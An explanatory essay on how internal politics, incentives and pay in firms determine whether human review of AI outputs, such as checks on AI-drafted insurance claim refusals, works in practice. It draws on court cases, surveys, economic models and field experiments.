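# How internal politics in firms shapes the oversight of AI

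## From a written rule to daily practice

Companies that use artificial intelligence usually write rules for it. They list approved tools, require a person to check certain outputs, or give someone the power to switch a system off. These arrangements make up AI oversight, which is the set of rules, checks and powers a firm uses to choose, monitor, correct and stop its AI systems. Whether and how a rule is followed in daily work depends on people whose pay, workload and standing it affects.

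Those people engage in organizational politics, which means using position, information and alliances inside a firm to protect or advance their own interests. This need not involve dishonesty. A manager who asks for a six-month delay because her team is short of staff is engaging in it, and she may be right. Economists describe the underlying relation as one between a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who does it but has their own aims and usually knows more about the work. A large firm is a chain of such pairs, in which a department head is the board's agent and the team leaders' principal.

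According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, and 16% used it daily. About half (49%) said their employer had integrated AI tools, but only 26% had heard a clear plan for doing so.

### An invented rule at an insurer

Suppose an insurer buys an AI system that reads claims and drafts the replies to customers. The board adopts a one-sentence rule: a trained employee must check every AI-drafted refusal of a claim. This rule is close to real law. Seven US states passed laws in 2026 that bar algorithms from making the final decision on a health insurer's refusal, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and at least six others already had rules on AI in such decisions.

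**The board** adopts the rule. Directors answer to shareholders and regulators, who like to see a policy, and passing one takes almost no effort at the time, though the burden falls on departments later. Directors can unintentionally make the rule ineffective at this stage if they give it no funding and never ask for evidence that it works. They then get only a one-line report each quarter that 100% of refusals were reviewed.

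**Legal staff** turn the sentence into a policy. They do well when the firm avoids fines and lawsuits, so they tend to prefer wording that the firm can easily prove it met. They have to decide whether "check" means reading the customer's file from the start or reading the draft and noticing nothing odd, and whether paying half a claim is a "refusal". Legislators have settled the same points in different ways. According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Washington's law requires the human reviewer to weigh the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances, while Iowa's requires that a qualified reviewer make the denial and that AI not be its sole basis. An Oklahoma proposal would require human review but not necessarily independent human judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States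 Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. An employee who skims the draft and agrees with it might satisfy the Oklahoma wording but would not satisfy Washington's.

Drafting can also widen a rule and soften it at the same time. A Florida bill closely resembled the invented rule. Before an insurer could deny a claim, a qualified person would have had to analyze it independently of any AI system, review the accuracy of the system's output, and determine that the claim was not payable. A subcommittee extended the bill to workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations, according to the Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). It also explicitly allowed AI to recommend denials and let insurers give the customer an identifier in place of the reviewer's name. An insurance lobbyist told the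 subcommittee that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can reduce errors, as Insurance Journal's *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch on Claims Denials* (2025) reported. The concern about delay has some force, since waiting also harms customers with valid claims. The bill died in the Senate's Rules Committee in March 2026, according to the Florida Senate's official bill page, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

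**The IT department** builds the screen on which the check takes place. Its managers answer for delivery dates and budgets, and a review screen competes for programmers with every other project. Delay comes easily: the AI system goes live in March, the review screen in September, and the rule waits for the screen. Design matters as well. If the software displays the AI's draft above a large "approve" button and puts the customer's file three clicks away, most reviewers will read the draft. If it keeps no record of when a reviewer opened the file, nobody can later tell a ten-minute check from a two-second one. (The Florida bill would have obliged insurers to record who made each refusal, when, and on what basis.)

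The department head decides how many people check the refusals, and her bonus depends on cost per claim. Suppose the AI system drafts 2,000 refusals a week and a careful check takes fifteen minutes. Checking them all would take 500 hours, or about fourteen reviewers working 35 hours each. If she has money for only four, each refusal gets a little over four minutes, and the rule loses most of its effect even though nobody decided against it.

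**The team leader** hands out the files, sets the pace and decides how to treat a reviewer who often disagrees with the system. Team leaders look good when the backlog is short. Companies can also set targets for how closely staff follow the system. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, case managers who oversaw patients' rehabilitation stays in nursing homes had to aim to keep stays within 3% of the length an algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, case managers who missed the target faced discipline or firing. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool for coverage determinations. Even if that is true, an employee who can lose her job for departing from a prediction has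 little reason to look for mistakes in it.

The employee who clicks "approve" ranks lowest in the chain. She has little formal authority but a good deal of real authority, since nobody above her knows whether she opened the file. She falls behind when she disagrees with a draft, because she has to write out her reasons instead of moving straight on to the next one.

A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna over PxDx, software that compares procedures with diagnoses, concerns how cursory a check can become. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), internal documents obtained by the news organization ProPublica showed an average of 1.2 seconds per rejected claim, and one medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 claims in a month. At that pace, 60,000 rejections take twenty hours. Cigna (2025), in its answer to the complaint, denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The health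 plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors operated the software. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests only whether the allegations would amount to a case if true, and they have not yet been proven.

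### Decoupling

Nobody at the hypothetical insurer has broken the rule, but the rule may still catch almost nothing. Sociologists use the term decoupling for cases where an organization keeps a rule on paper while daily work goes on without it. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which distinguishes an organization's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) from what its members do all day.

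Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures because they are required by law or expected by the public and the professions, rather than because they coordinate work well, as older theories held. An organization that complies gains legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure helps with the work. But the expected rules are general, the work is particular, and following the rules to the letter takes time and money. Close inspection would only put the mismatch on record, so organizations keep the structure, let practice vary, and inspect as little as they can, or only ceremonially. They also change what they count. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan wrote. An insurer does the same when it reports how many reviews it completed but not how many wrong refusals it caught.

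Another reason the theory fits claims handling is that a wrongful refusal is hard to see from outside and often comes to light only if the customer appeals. Meyer and Rowan expected structure and work to be more loosely linked where outsiders cannot easily judge the product.

Decoupling and organizational politics offer different explanations of why practice departs from a written rule. Meyer and Rowan complained that earlier writers treated informal practice as a device for deviant or factional ends and overlooked how much of it rests on good faith: people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and work things out backstage. On that view, the four reviewers with four minutes per file are coping with their workload. On the political view, somebody gains from the short reviews, and one should ask who. Both accounts imply the same gap between paper and practice but suggest different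 repairs. Punishing reviewers does nothing about an impossible workload, and extra staff may do little if a manager's bonus still depends on fast refusals. The 1977 article is not enough to settle which account fits a given firm, because it is a work of theory, illustrated mainly with schools and hospitals. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether loosely coupled organizations do worse overall.

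### Adopting a tool and making a control work

Discussions of "AI adoption" often confuse whether people use an AI tool with whether the control attached to it works. The Florida analysis cites a survey by insurance commissioners in which 88% of 193 auto insurers used AI or machine learning or planned to. That figure doesn't show whether any of them checks the output well.

Adoption is weak evidence that a tool changes much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

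Controls can be measured more directly. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. They propose that firms track the time per review, the rate at which reviewers overrule the system, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers detect. The last measure is the most informative. Suppose the insurer plants 100 wrong refusals in the queue. The board would read "100% reviewed" whether reviewers stopped 90 of them or only five, but the control works only in the first case. The paper offers a framework and does not estimate how common fictional oversight is.

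Internal politics can keep a firm from choosing the more accurate way to handle claims. Claims handlers who fear for their jobs may block an AI system that would have made fewer mistakes than they do. A sales director who has promised investors faster claims may force through a system that makes more mistakes than the handlers, and reduce human review to a formality. But self-interest can also strengthen oversight. The same handlers have good reason to demand a slow, thorough human check. If they are strong enough to get one that management would have skipped, customers benefit, even though the handlers were trying to protect their jobs.

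Management writing pays most attention to the blocking of useful tools. Li, Zhu and Hua (2025), in *Overcoming the Organizational Barriers to AI Adoption*, blame fear of replacement, rigid workflows and entrenched power structures for failed AI projects. In a survey of over 100 top executives, they found that 45% considered the returns on AI below expectations and 10% considered them above. But these executives also approved the spending, and blaming resistance within the organization is more comfortable for them than concluding that they bought the wrong thing.

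### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best way to answer questions of cause and effect. A researcher could give a random half of the insurer's reviewers four minutes per file and the other half fifteen, plant the same errors in both queues, and count how many each group catches. A large difference would be due to the time allowed. But volunteers in a laboratory don't risk losing a bonus or quarreling with a boss, so experiments reveal more about attention than about politics.

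For questions of how common something is, the best source is a survey with a random sample, preferably a panel survey, which puts the same questions to the same people or firms repeatedly. Even sound surveys diverge widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compared three of them for late 2025:

- 18% of US firms had adopted AI.
- 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work.
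- 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three can be true at once. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the fewer than 1% with 250 or more provide over half of all employment, and the largest firms adopt AI most. The wording of survey questions also affects the estimates. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function, and reported adoption in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes European firms' apparent lead over American ones to the same difference in questions. Yotzov and colleagues note that estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten across recent studies.

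Politics may also affect the answers. Allen suggests that firms and staff may have underreported AI use at first, when companies were worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. The surveys also measure only AI use, not whether a check catches errors.

Documents are better than questionnaires for learning what happened inside a particular firm. Few managers would tell a pollster that staff must stay within 1% of an algorithm's prediction. Leaked documents are selective, because a source chose what to pass on, and the company usually disputes the context. Courts can force wider disclosure. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial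 Lawsuit*. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and whether the case could proceed as a class action had not yet been decided.

A final court judgment is stronger still, as is an award by an arbitrator (a private judge who settles disputes between an employer and a union), because both sides have had the chance to challenge the evidence. But each decision concerns only one firm and exists only because someone had the means and the will to fight, so these decisions are a poor guide to the typical workplace.

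Interviews are the best way to learn why people acted as they did, and sometimes the only way to learn that a rule is no longer followed. But people tend to make their motives sound better to an interviewer. A department head might call her delay prudent, for example. A few dozen interviews also cannot establish how many department heads delay.

Vendor surveys, run or paid for by companies with something to sell, come last. They often recruit respondents through paid web panels, where it can be unclear who is answering, and an alarming result helps the company sell its remedy. The technology press then repeats striking percentages of uncertain quality. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. Gallup, using a random sample, found that 53% of all US employees use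 AI at work, openly or secretly. Office workers probably use AI more than the average employee, so both figures could be right, but only if most office workers who use AI are using banned tools.

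## Why employees can block or empty what owners want

Since the 1980s, economists have modeled situations like that of the insurer's reviewer, whose bosses can't tell whether she opened the file. None of their models depends on the employee being lazy or hostile.

### Approval without knowledge

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but she often won't, because he knows more and she might choose something worse.

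Suppose the insurer's chief operating officer must approve every new AI system, and a project lead in the claims department looks for systems to propose. Many are on sale, and they all look alike at first. Some are so bad that choosing one at random would be worse than buying nothing. The chief operating officer studies the systems and has probability E of learning what each is worth. The project lead does the same, with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by studying harder, but that takes time.

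If the boss is informed, she picks her own favorite. If only the project lead is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, he proposes his favorite and she approves it. If neither is informed, the firm buys nothing. The boss approves every purchase, but with E = 0.2 and e = 0.7, her choice prevails in 20% of cases and the project lead's in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. In the remaining 24%, the firm buys nothing.

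She might respond by studying the candidates more closely herself, so that E rises to 0.5. She would gain a lot of control if he kept working as hard, but his research helps him only when she is uninformed, since otherwise she ignores his proposal. In the model he works until the cost of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from getting his favorite, so e falls as E rises. If his costs rise with the square of his effort, e is proportional to 1 − E and falls from 0.7 to about 0.44.

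| | Boss's choice | Project lead's choice | Nothing chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.2, e = 0.7 | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| E = 0.5, e still 0.7 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| E = 0.5, e falls to 0.44 | 50% | 22% | 28% |

Whether she gains from supervising him closely depends on how similar their interests are. If he mostly wants what she wants, close supervision can waste both people's time. When his favorite gives her, on average, half of what her own favorite would, her expected gain rises from 48% to 61% of the best possible result. When his favorite gives her 90%, her expected gain falls from 70.4% to 69.7%, even before counting the hours she spent.

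This result doesn't apply to every AI control. Aghion and Tirole point out that their model concerns choices where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where both sides know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more monitoring makes people behave better. The model fits the choice of an AI system, but not whether reviewers open the customer's file before approving a refusal. Both sides know that skipping the file is wrong, so a manager who checks for it discourages little initiative.

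The basic model also assumes that the subordinate's preferred option never harms the boss, which is why an uninformed boss approves it. An AI system that wrongly refuses claims could harm her a great deal. Aghion and Tirole address this case in a footnote, where the boss can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. A sign-off that requires test results works the same way and gives her some real authority even if she has never studied the candidates. But it works only if she can verify the evidence, which she can't do from a slide that reads "accuracy validated."

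The project lead may also know things that would make the boss's own research easier, such as which vendors have had complaints. He gains from telling her only if the share of his benefit he would keep when she decides is larger than e. If e is 0.7, a project lead who would keep half his benefit says nothing, while one who would keep 80% tells her. The project leads who would lose most from the boss's decision are therefore the least likely to give her the information she needs for a good sign-off.

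Overload and urgency also shift real authority from bosses to their subordinates. A boss with many subordinates has less time to study each proposal, and one facing a deadline is more likely to approve after a cursory look. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates show more initiative when their boss plainly has no time to interfere. This complicates the design of AI oversight, because the same lack of time lets poor systems through.

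### Paying for half of a job

Real authority explains what employees can get away with, but much of what they want to do with it depends on pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In its leading example, a school pays teachers for test scores, and they may respond by working harder on basic skills and neglecting curiosity and writing, which the tests miss.

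The insurer's team leader is in a similar position. In a 40-hour week she spends 28 hours getting replies out to customers and 12 rereading approved refusals for errors her reviewers missed. On a flat salary she loses nothing by dividing her time this way, so she does as the firm asks. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and don't much mind how they split it.)

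Now the firm adds a bonus of $1 per reply, and she can get ten more replies out with each extra hour she spends on delivery. Each hour of checking therefore costs her $10 in lost bonus, or $120 a week for all twelve hours. If an hour of checking is as tiring as an hour of delivery, she gains by moving all twelve hours to delivery. The department's figures then show 120 more replies a week, but not that the checking has stopped. Real team leaders have consciences and worry about scandals, so most would probably keep some checking, but the bonus would still give them a reason to cut it each week.

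How large should the bonus be? When measured output doesn't depend on luck, the formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom reduces to

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value to the firm of one more hour of delivery, B₂ the value of one more hour of checking, and d the hours of checking lost for each extra hour of delivery. Suppose an hour of delivery is worth $60 and an hour of checking $100, and each extra hour of delivery displaces half an hour of checking. The right bonus is then $10 per hour of delivery. A firm that ignored checking would offer the full $60. At d = 0.6 the right bonus is zero.

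Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured duty, and the worker doesn't care how hours are split between duties, the best contract of this kind has no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. These results depend on d, though, which can be negative. For example, a team leader who rereads refusals may learn which drafts tend to go wrong and clear the rest faster. Each duty then makes the other easier, so a delivery bonus encourages both.

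Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit bonus on sales or profit. That fits the idea that owners limit short-term rewards to protect things they can't easily measure, such as the store's long-term value. But franchisees differ from salaried managers in other ways, so the comparison doesn't test that idea.

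The theory suggests splitting the job so that one person takes the duties that are easy to measure and earns a bonus, while another takes the rest on a fixed salary. At the insurer, the team leader would stay responsible for delivery and a separate employee would do the checking. Alternatively, the firm could make checking measurable, for instance by planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose. A bonus for using AI tools would not help, since staff can raise a usage count without doing better work.

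### Lobbying the boss

Employees also try to change the rule itself. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, traced this to the cost of changing jobs and to ordinary employment contracts, which usually don't compensate people for decisions the firm makes after hiring them. If an executive can choose whose team shrinks, the people affected have good reason to spend working time persuading her.

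Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity*, call the resulting losses influence costs. If the insurer's AI committee can exempt one of ten departments from human review, and each department spends 40 hours on its application, 400 hours go into lobbying and nine departments get nothing for it. The committee may also pick the wrong department, because each applicant showed it only flattering figures. If the firm tries to prevent this, for example by forbidding departments to contact the committee, the committee loses the information they could have provided. Milgrom and Roberts count that loss as an influence cost too.

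Bosses would often like to promise to ignore lobbying. But when a department brings them relevant information, using it is usually sensible, and employees can anticipate this. Bosses also depend on the people affected by their decisions for facts. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which must rely on the military for information about military spending. Congress knows that rivalry between the services and personal ambition influence what it is told, but it still can't work out what the officers know.

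Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Tenneco, a conglomerate that bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and resolved to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston paid its key people large production bonuses, but a Tenneco executive spoke of the need to apply the same standard of pay to everyone. Within a year, 34% of Houston's management and 25% of its exploration staff had left. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that misjudgment and lobbying by other divisions both played a part, though they have no direct evidence of the lobbying. Tenneco could not bind itself to leave Houston alone, and a firm that promises its AI reviewers independence has the same difficulty.

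One remedy is to make people care less about the outcome. Milgrom and Roberts describe large Japanese firms of the time, where secure jobs, narrow pay differences and promotion by seniority let employees take part in decisions with little to gain by slanting them. Milgrom instead proposes removing the boss's discretion where a decision matters a lot to employees but little to the organization. Which of two similar teams gets a new AI tool first might be such a decision, and the firm could draw lots. Whether a person must check claim refusals matters more to the organization, since a wrong answer harms customers. A fixed rule on that question would prevent lobbying, but the firm would also lose the chance to use what the claims staff know.

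### The soccer-ball experiment in Sialkot

The models are plausible but theoretical. The best field test of them so far took place in Sialkot, Pakistan, where firms make about 30 million soccer balls a year, roughly 40% of the world's output. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a better cutting tool for these firms, gave it to some of them at random, and observed what happened. A 2014 draft of the article gives the details.

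A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. A cutter stamps them out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together neatly but pentagons leave gaps, so even experienced cutters wasted 20–24% of the sheet with the usual die. The new die used a tighter arrangement of pentagons, already known to mathematicians, and raised the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to about 272. It cut total costs by roughly 1%, which mattered because average profit margins were only 8%. The median firm stood to save $493 a month and would have recovered the cost of switching in 37 days.

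In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 firms, $300 in cash (the price of the die) to 18 others, and nothing to the remaining 79. They expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how the idea then spread to other firms. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used the die for more than 1,000 balls, and one firm that had received nothing had also adopted it.

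That firm was one of the largest in the city and had bought 32 of the dies on nine occasions, so the tool evidently worked. It paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a performance bonus, while more than 90% of firms paid a pure piece rate, a fixed sum for each piece.

The new die was slower to use, at least at first, so cutters on piece rates would earn less per hour. The researchers cautiously estimated that cutting pentagons took 50% longer. Pentagons made up about a third of the work, so a cutter's whole job would take about 17% longer and his hourly earnings would fall by about 14%. He gained nothing from the leather he saved. When the researchers asked 18 of the firms with the die why they weren't using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

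Some cutters also misled their employers. One told the research team privately that the new die gave him 10 to 12 extra pieces per sheet. When the owner asked, the cutter said two to four. The owner then told him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he got 275 pieces in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die. A cutter at another firm turned down a payment for demonstrating it because the money was "not worth all the tensions in future".

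These payments were part of a second experiment, which began in September 2013. The researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. Sixteen got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. At each of the other 15, the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings for each. They included printers because the new pattern changed their work as well. To get the money, the worker had to show the owner within a month that he could use the die competently.

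Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Of the 13 that received the offer, eight accepted it and five went on to adopt the die. None of the 13 that received only a reminder adopted it. If the offer had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five adopters being in the group that received it. J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, estimates in its summary *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* that the offer raised the probability of adoption by 27–32 percentage points.

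The result is strong for such a small sample, but it doesn't isolate the effect of money, because owners in the paid group also heard why their workers might object and saw the die work. Where a cutter had been understating the yield, the demonstration may have mattered as much as the $150. Either explanation fits the idea that adoption stalled because workers had the information while the gains went to owners.

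Oddly, the owners didn't solve the problem themselves. Cutting labor accounted for less than 1% of the cost of a ball, so an owner could have covered the cutter's lost earnings for under 0.2% of that cost. Atkin and colleagues offer two explanations but can't distinguish between them: owners may not have thought of changing the pay scheme, or they may have thought it too much trouble for a tool they doubted. A firm makes the same mistake when it adds a slow human check to AI output but keeps paying workers per file.

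### An accounting system that moved power

People also defend things other than pay. Markus (1983), in *Power, Politics, and MIS Implementation*, compared three explanations of why employees resist new information systems: something in the people themselves, poor design, or how a particular design fits the organization around it. She favored the last. Her main case is an accounting system at a chemical and energy company she called Golden Triangle, which she described at length in a 1980 working paper.

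Before 1975, accountants in each division kept their own financial records and sent summaries to headquarters. They could explain an unusual month before anyone above them saw the numbers. A new system then put every transaction into one database controlled by the corporate accountants, who could look into a division's affairs whenever they liked.

The corporate accountants were delighted with the new system, but the divisional accountants wrote angry memos, and their complaints led to two task forces. One division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, which took twice the effort, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two differed. The division stopped only when somebody took the ledgers away.

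Many of the complaints were true. The system often broke down, reports came late, and the divisions had the chore of entering data. But these faults don't fully explain the resistance, which continued after the company had largely fixed them by March 1978. About a year later, divisional accountants had grudgingly accepted the system for financial reporting but still resisted using it to analyze the profits of individual products, where they stood to lose the most control.

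Personality doesn't explain the pattern well either, since people on both sides were accountants at the same company and their opinions divided by department. In Markus's second case, which shows this more clearly, a manufacturer introduced a production-planning system at two plants she called Athens and Capital City. Athens had more experience with computers, and the new system was based on one it already had. But Athens supplied parts to Capital City, often late, and the system would expose its delays. Capital City switched over enthusiastically, while Athens held out until the division manager threatened to take away control of its systems staff. Athens then complied only formally, entering data in the new system for headquarters while running the plant on its old one. It corrected errors only in the old system, so the headquarters data gradually became less accurate. This is what Meyer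 and Rowan call decoupling, and here an identifiable group gained from it.

Markus called the evidence from her two cases "little more than suggestive". She reconstructed events afterward from interviews and documents, and it is easier to find a lost interest once you know who resisted. Staff at Athens also had a working alternative, which alone could explain why they disliked a replacement. Still, her account yields a prediction that firms can check in advance. Resistance should come from whoever loses control over information, and it should be stronger when a rival department gains that control than when a superior does. Departments would therefore be likely to resist an AI monitoring screen that shows a central risk team how often each of them overrules the system.

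### When the objectors are right

The median Sialkot factory had only about 20 employees and no union, and an owner who doubted his cutter could walk over and watch him cut a sheet. An executive at a large insurer can't check that quickly whether an AI system refuses claims it should approve, so false reports should survive longer in a large firm. On the other hand, large firms can afford specialists to run proper tests, and many of their employees earn salaries, which weakens the particular motive the cutters had. The experiment makes it credible that conflicts of interest can stop a useful tool, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in large companies.

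The models make it tempting to treat every objection as self-interest, even when the objection may be correct. In Sialkot the researchers knew that the die worked because they had counted the pentagons. Executives who buy AI systems rarely have such clear evidence. A claims handler who says that a system misreads medical files may be protecting her job, but she may also be right, and because she reads the files, she is often the first person in the firm who could know.

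The researchers' die cut four pentagons at a time, and 19 of the 35 firms that received it exchanged it for a two-pentagon version, which was easier to maneuver. The users had found a real fault in a design that worked in theory. At Golden Triangle, the accountants who wanted to keep control of their data also reported the breakdowns and the clumsy data entry. The company improved the system partly because they complained, so dismissing them as obstructive would have left it with a worse one.

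A firm can learn something by fixing the stated fault and seeing whether the objection goes away, as Markus did in retrospect. It can also ask people who gain from the system, but do the same work as the objectors, whether they see the same fault. Corporate accountants at Golden Triangle would not have been much help, since they never had to enter the data.

The best approach is probably to temporarily remove the objector's stake and test the tool. The insurer could guarantee reviewers their usual pay for four weeks, regardless of speed, and have them work through files containing planted errors, half with the new AI system and half without. If they catch fewer errors with it, the complaint was about the tool. If they catch more and get faster with practice, pay was probably the obstacle, and the firm can change it. But the guarantee has to cover what people fear. The Sialkot cutters mostly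 faced a temporary drop in earnings, which a month's money could offset. A reviewer who expects to lose her job if the trial succeeds has a reason to do badly in it, even with four weeks of guaranteed pay.

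## Middle managers: slowing, promoting or pretending

A middle manager usually decides whether to run a trial like that, and she has a stake in the result too. Middle managers run a department or a group of teams and answer to more senior managers, as the head of claims does at the invented insurer. Headquarters may have chosen the AI system, but she often has real authority over what it does in her department. Researchers call such a manager a gatekeeper, meaning someone who can speed, slow or reshape a unit's use of a technology.

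A middle manager divides the department's budget, so she can decide whether to pay for the review screen this year or next. She decides how many people check refusals and how many answer customers. She can grant exceptions, such as letting a team skip the check until it clears a backlog. She also writes the monthly report from which executives learn how the system is doing.

This power is more official for some managers than for others. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Only 14% said that headquarters alone decided which technology their team adopted, while 25% said the team decided mostly or entirely by itself. More of them, about 40%, said their team mostly or entirely controlled hiring.

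### What AI can cost a manager, or bring her

A manager's pay grade and standing often depend on how many people she manages, so an AI system that does the work of a third of her staff may shrink her job as well as theirs. In the same survey, 15% of American managers and 10% of British ones reported an AI hiring freeze at their firm. Her own job may also be cut, and managers read forecasts of such cuts. *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers* (Julia Shin and Sandra Sucher, 2026) cites a prediction by the consultancy Gartner that 20% of organizations would use AI in 2026 to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management positions.

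Managers also risk losing status. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard points out that the managers who control whether a firm adopts AI could have their own judgment and authority automated. If an insurer's head of claims was promoted for spotting doubtful claims, software that spots them faster makes her stand out less.

A manager's incentives also depend on when credit and blame arrive and who gets them. Savings appear in the next quarter's figures, but a wrongful refusal may take a year to surface through an appeal. A manager who expects a promotion within months can gain from adopting the system quickly and leaving the errors to her successor, while one who expects to stay for ten years has more reason to be careful. Delay is the safest course for a claims manager if the chief operating officer will get the credit for the savings and her department will get the blame for the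 mistakes.

### The "frozen middle"

Business writers often blame stalled AI projects on middle managers, whom some call the "frozen middle". *The way to get middle managers to embrace AI?* (Ang, 2025) gives the usual version, in which entry-level workers experiment freely and top executives see strategic value, but middle managers struggle to connect the two. Ang recommends investing in people before technology. LinkedIn, where she is an executive, sells training courses and may benefit from this advice.

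In surveys, however, managers are mostly positive about AI. Before Merritt and colleagues showed their respondents anything about AI, 76% had a positive view of it and only 5.5% a negative one. About 70% expected their team to use more AI over the next year, and fewer than 3% expected it to use less.

Managers also use AI more than the people they manage. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analyzed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees surveyed repeatedly since 2023. In late 2025, around 30% of supervisors used AI at least a few times a week, compared with a little over 20% of employees who manage nobody and a little over 40% of senior leaders. Employees who manage nobody include veteran specialists as well as beginners, so this doesn't directly contradict Ang's claim about the entry level. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers are slow to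 adopt AI while the people above and below them are enthusiastic about it.

A manager who likes AI in general may still not want a particular system in their own department. And a few hostile managers can stall many projects. Suppose a rollout needs the active help of ten managers, any of whom could quietly stop it, and each has a 5.5% chance of being hostile. The chance that none is hostile is 0.945 to the tenth power, or about 57%. So more than four in ten such projects would run into at least one opponent, even though almost 95% of managers had nothing against AI. An executive who has watched several projects fail this way could sincerely conclude that middle managers in general resist AI.

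Some advocates of the theory now distinguish among middle managers. IADS's *Middle Managers Will Make or Break AI Adoption* (2026) summarizes a Harvard Business Review article that still sees middle managers as the source of the problem but sorts them into five types, from skeptics to enthusiastic experimenters and "catalysts". If some managers are driving adoption, "frozen" does not describe the group well.

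### An experiment on what makes managers pull back

The survey by Merritt and colleagues was also an experiment. In November 2025 they recruited managers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and required each to supervise at least one employee. Each manager then watched one of three videos, which a computer picked at random. All lasted about two minutes and had the same narrator:

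- The control video gave neutral facts about AI companies, such as where they have their headquarters.
- The productivity video cited studies in which AI helped programmers finish tasks 56% faster and raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14%.
- The job-loss video cited an estimate that AI could automate over half the tasks in 46% of occupations, and a study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs.

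Afterward, the managers answered questions about their plans. The researchers combined the answers into four scores and compared each group with the control group. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the answers are.

| | Job-loss video | Productivity video |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to adopt AI | −0.43 | +0.03 |
| Willingness to argue for AI at work | −0.46 | +0.11 |
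| Staffing plans | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Willingness to argue for hiring and against layoffs | 0.00 | −0.07 |

A fall of 0.43 means about two in three managers who saw the job-loss video scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. On staffing plans, about 58% did. These are large effects for a short video. Merritt and colleagues note that similar experiments on climate policy, immigration and redistribution changed opinions much less.

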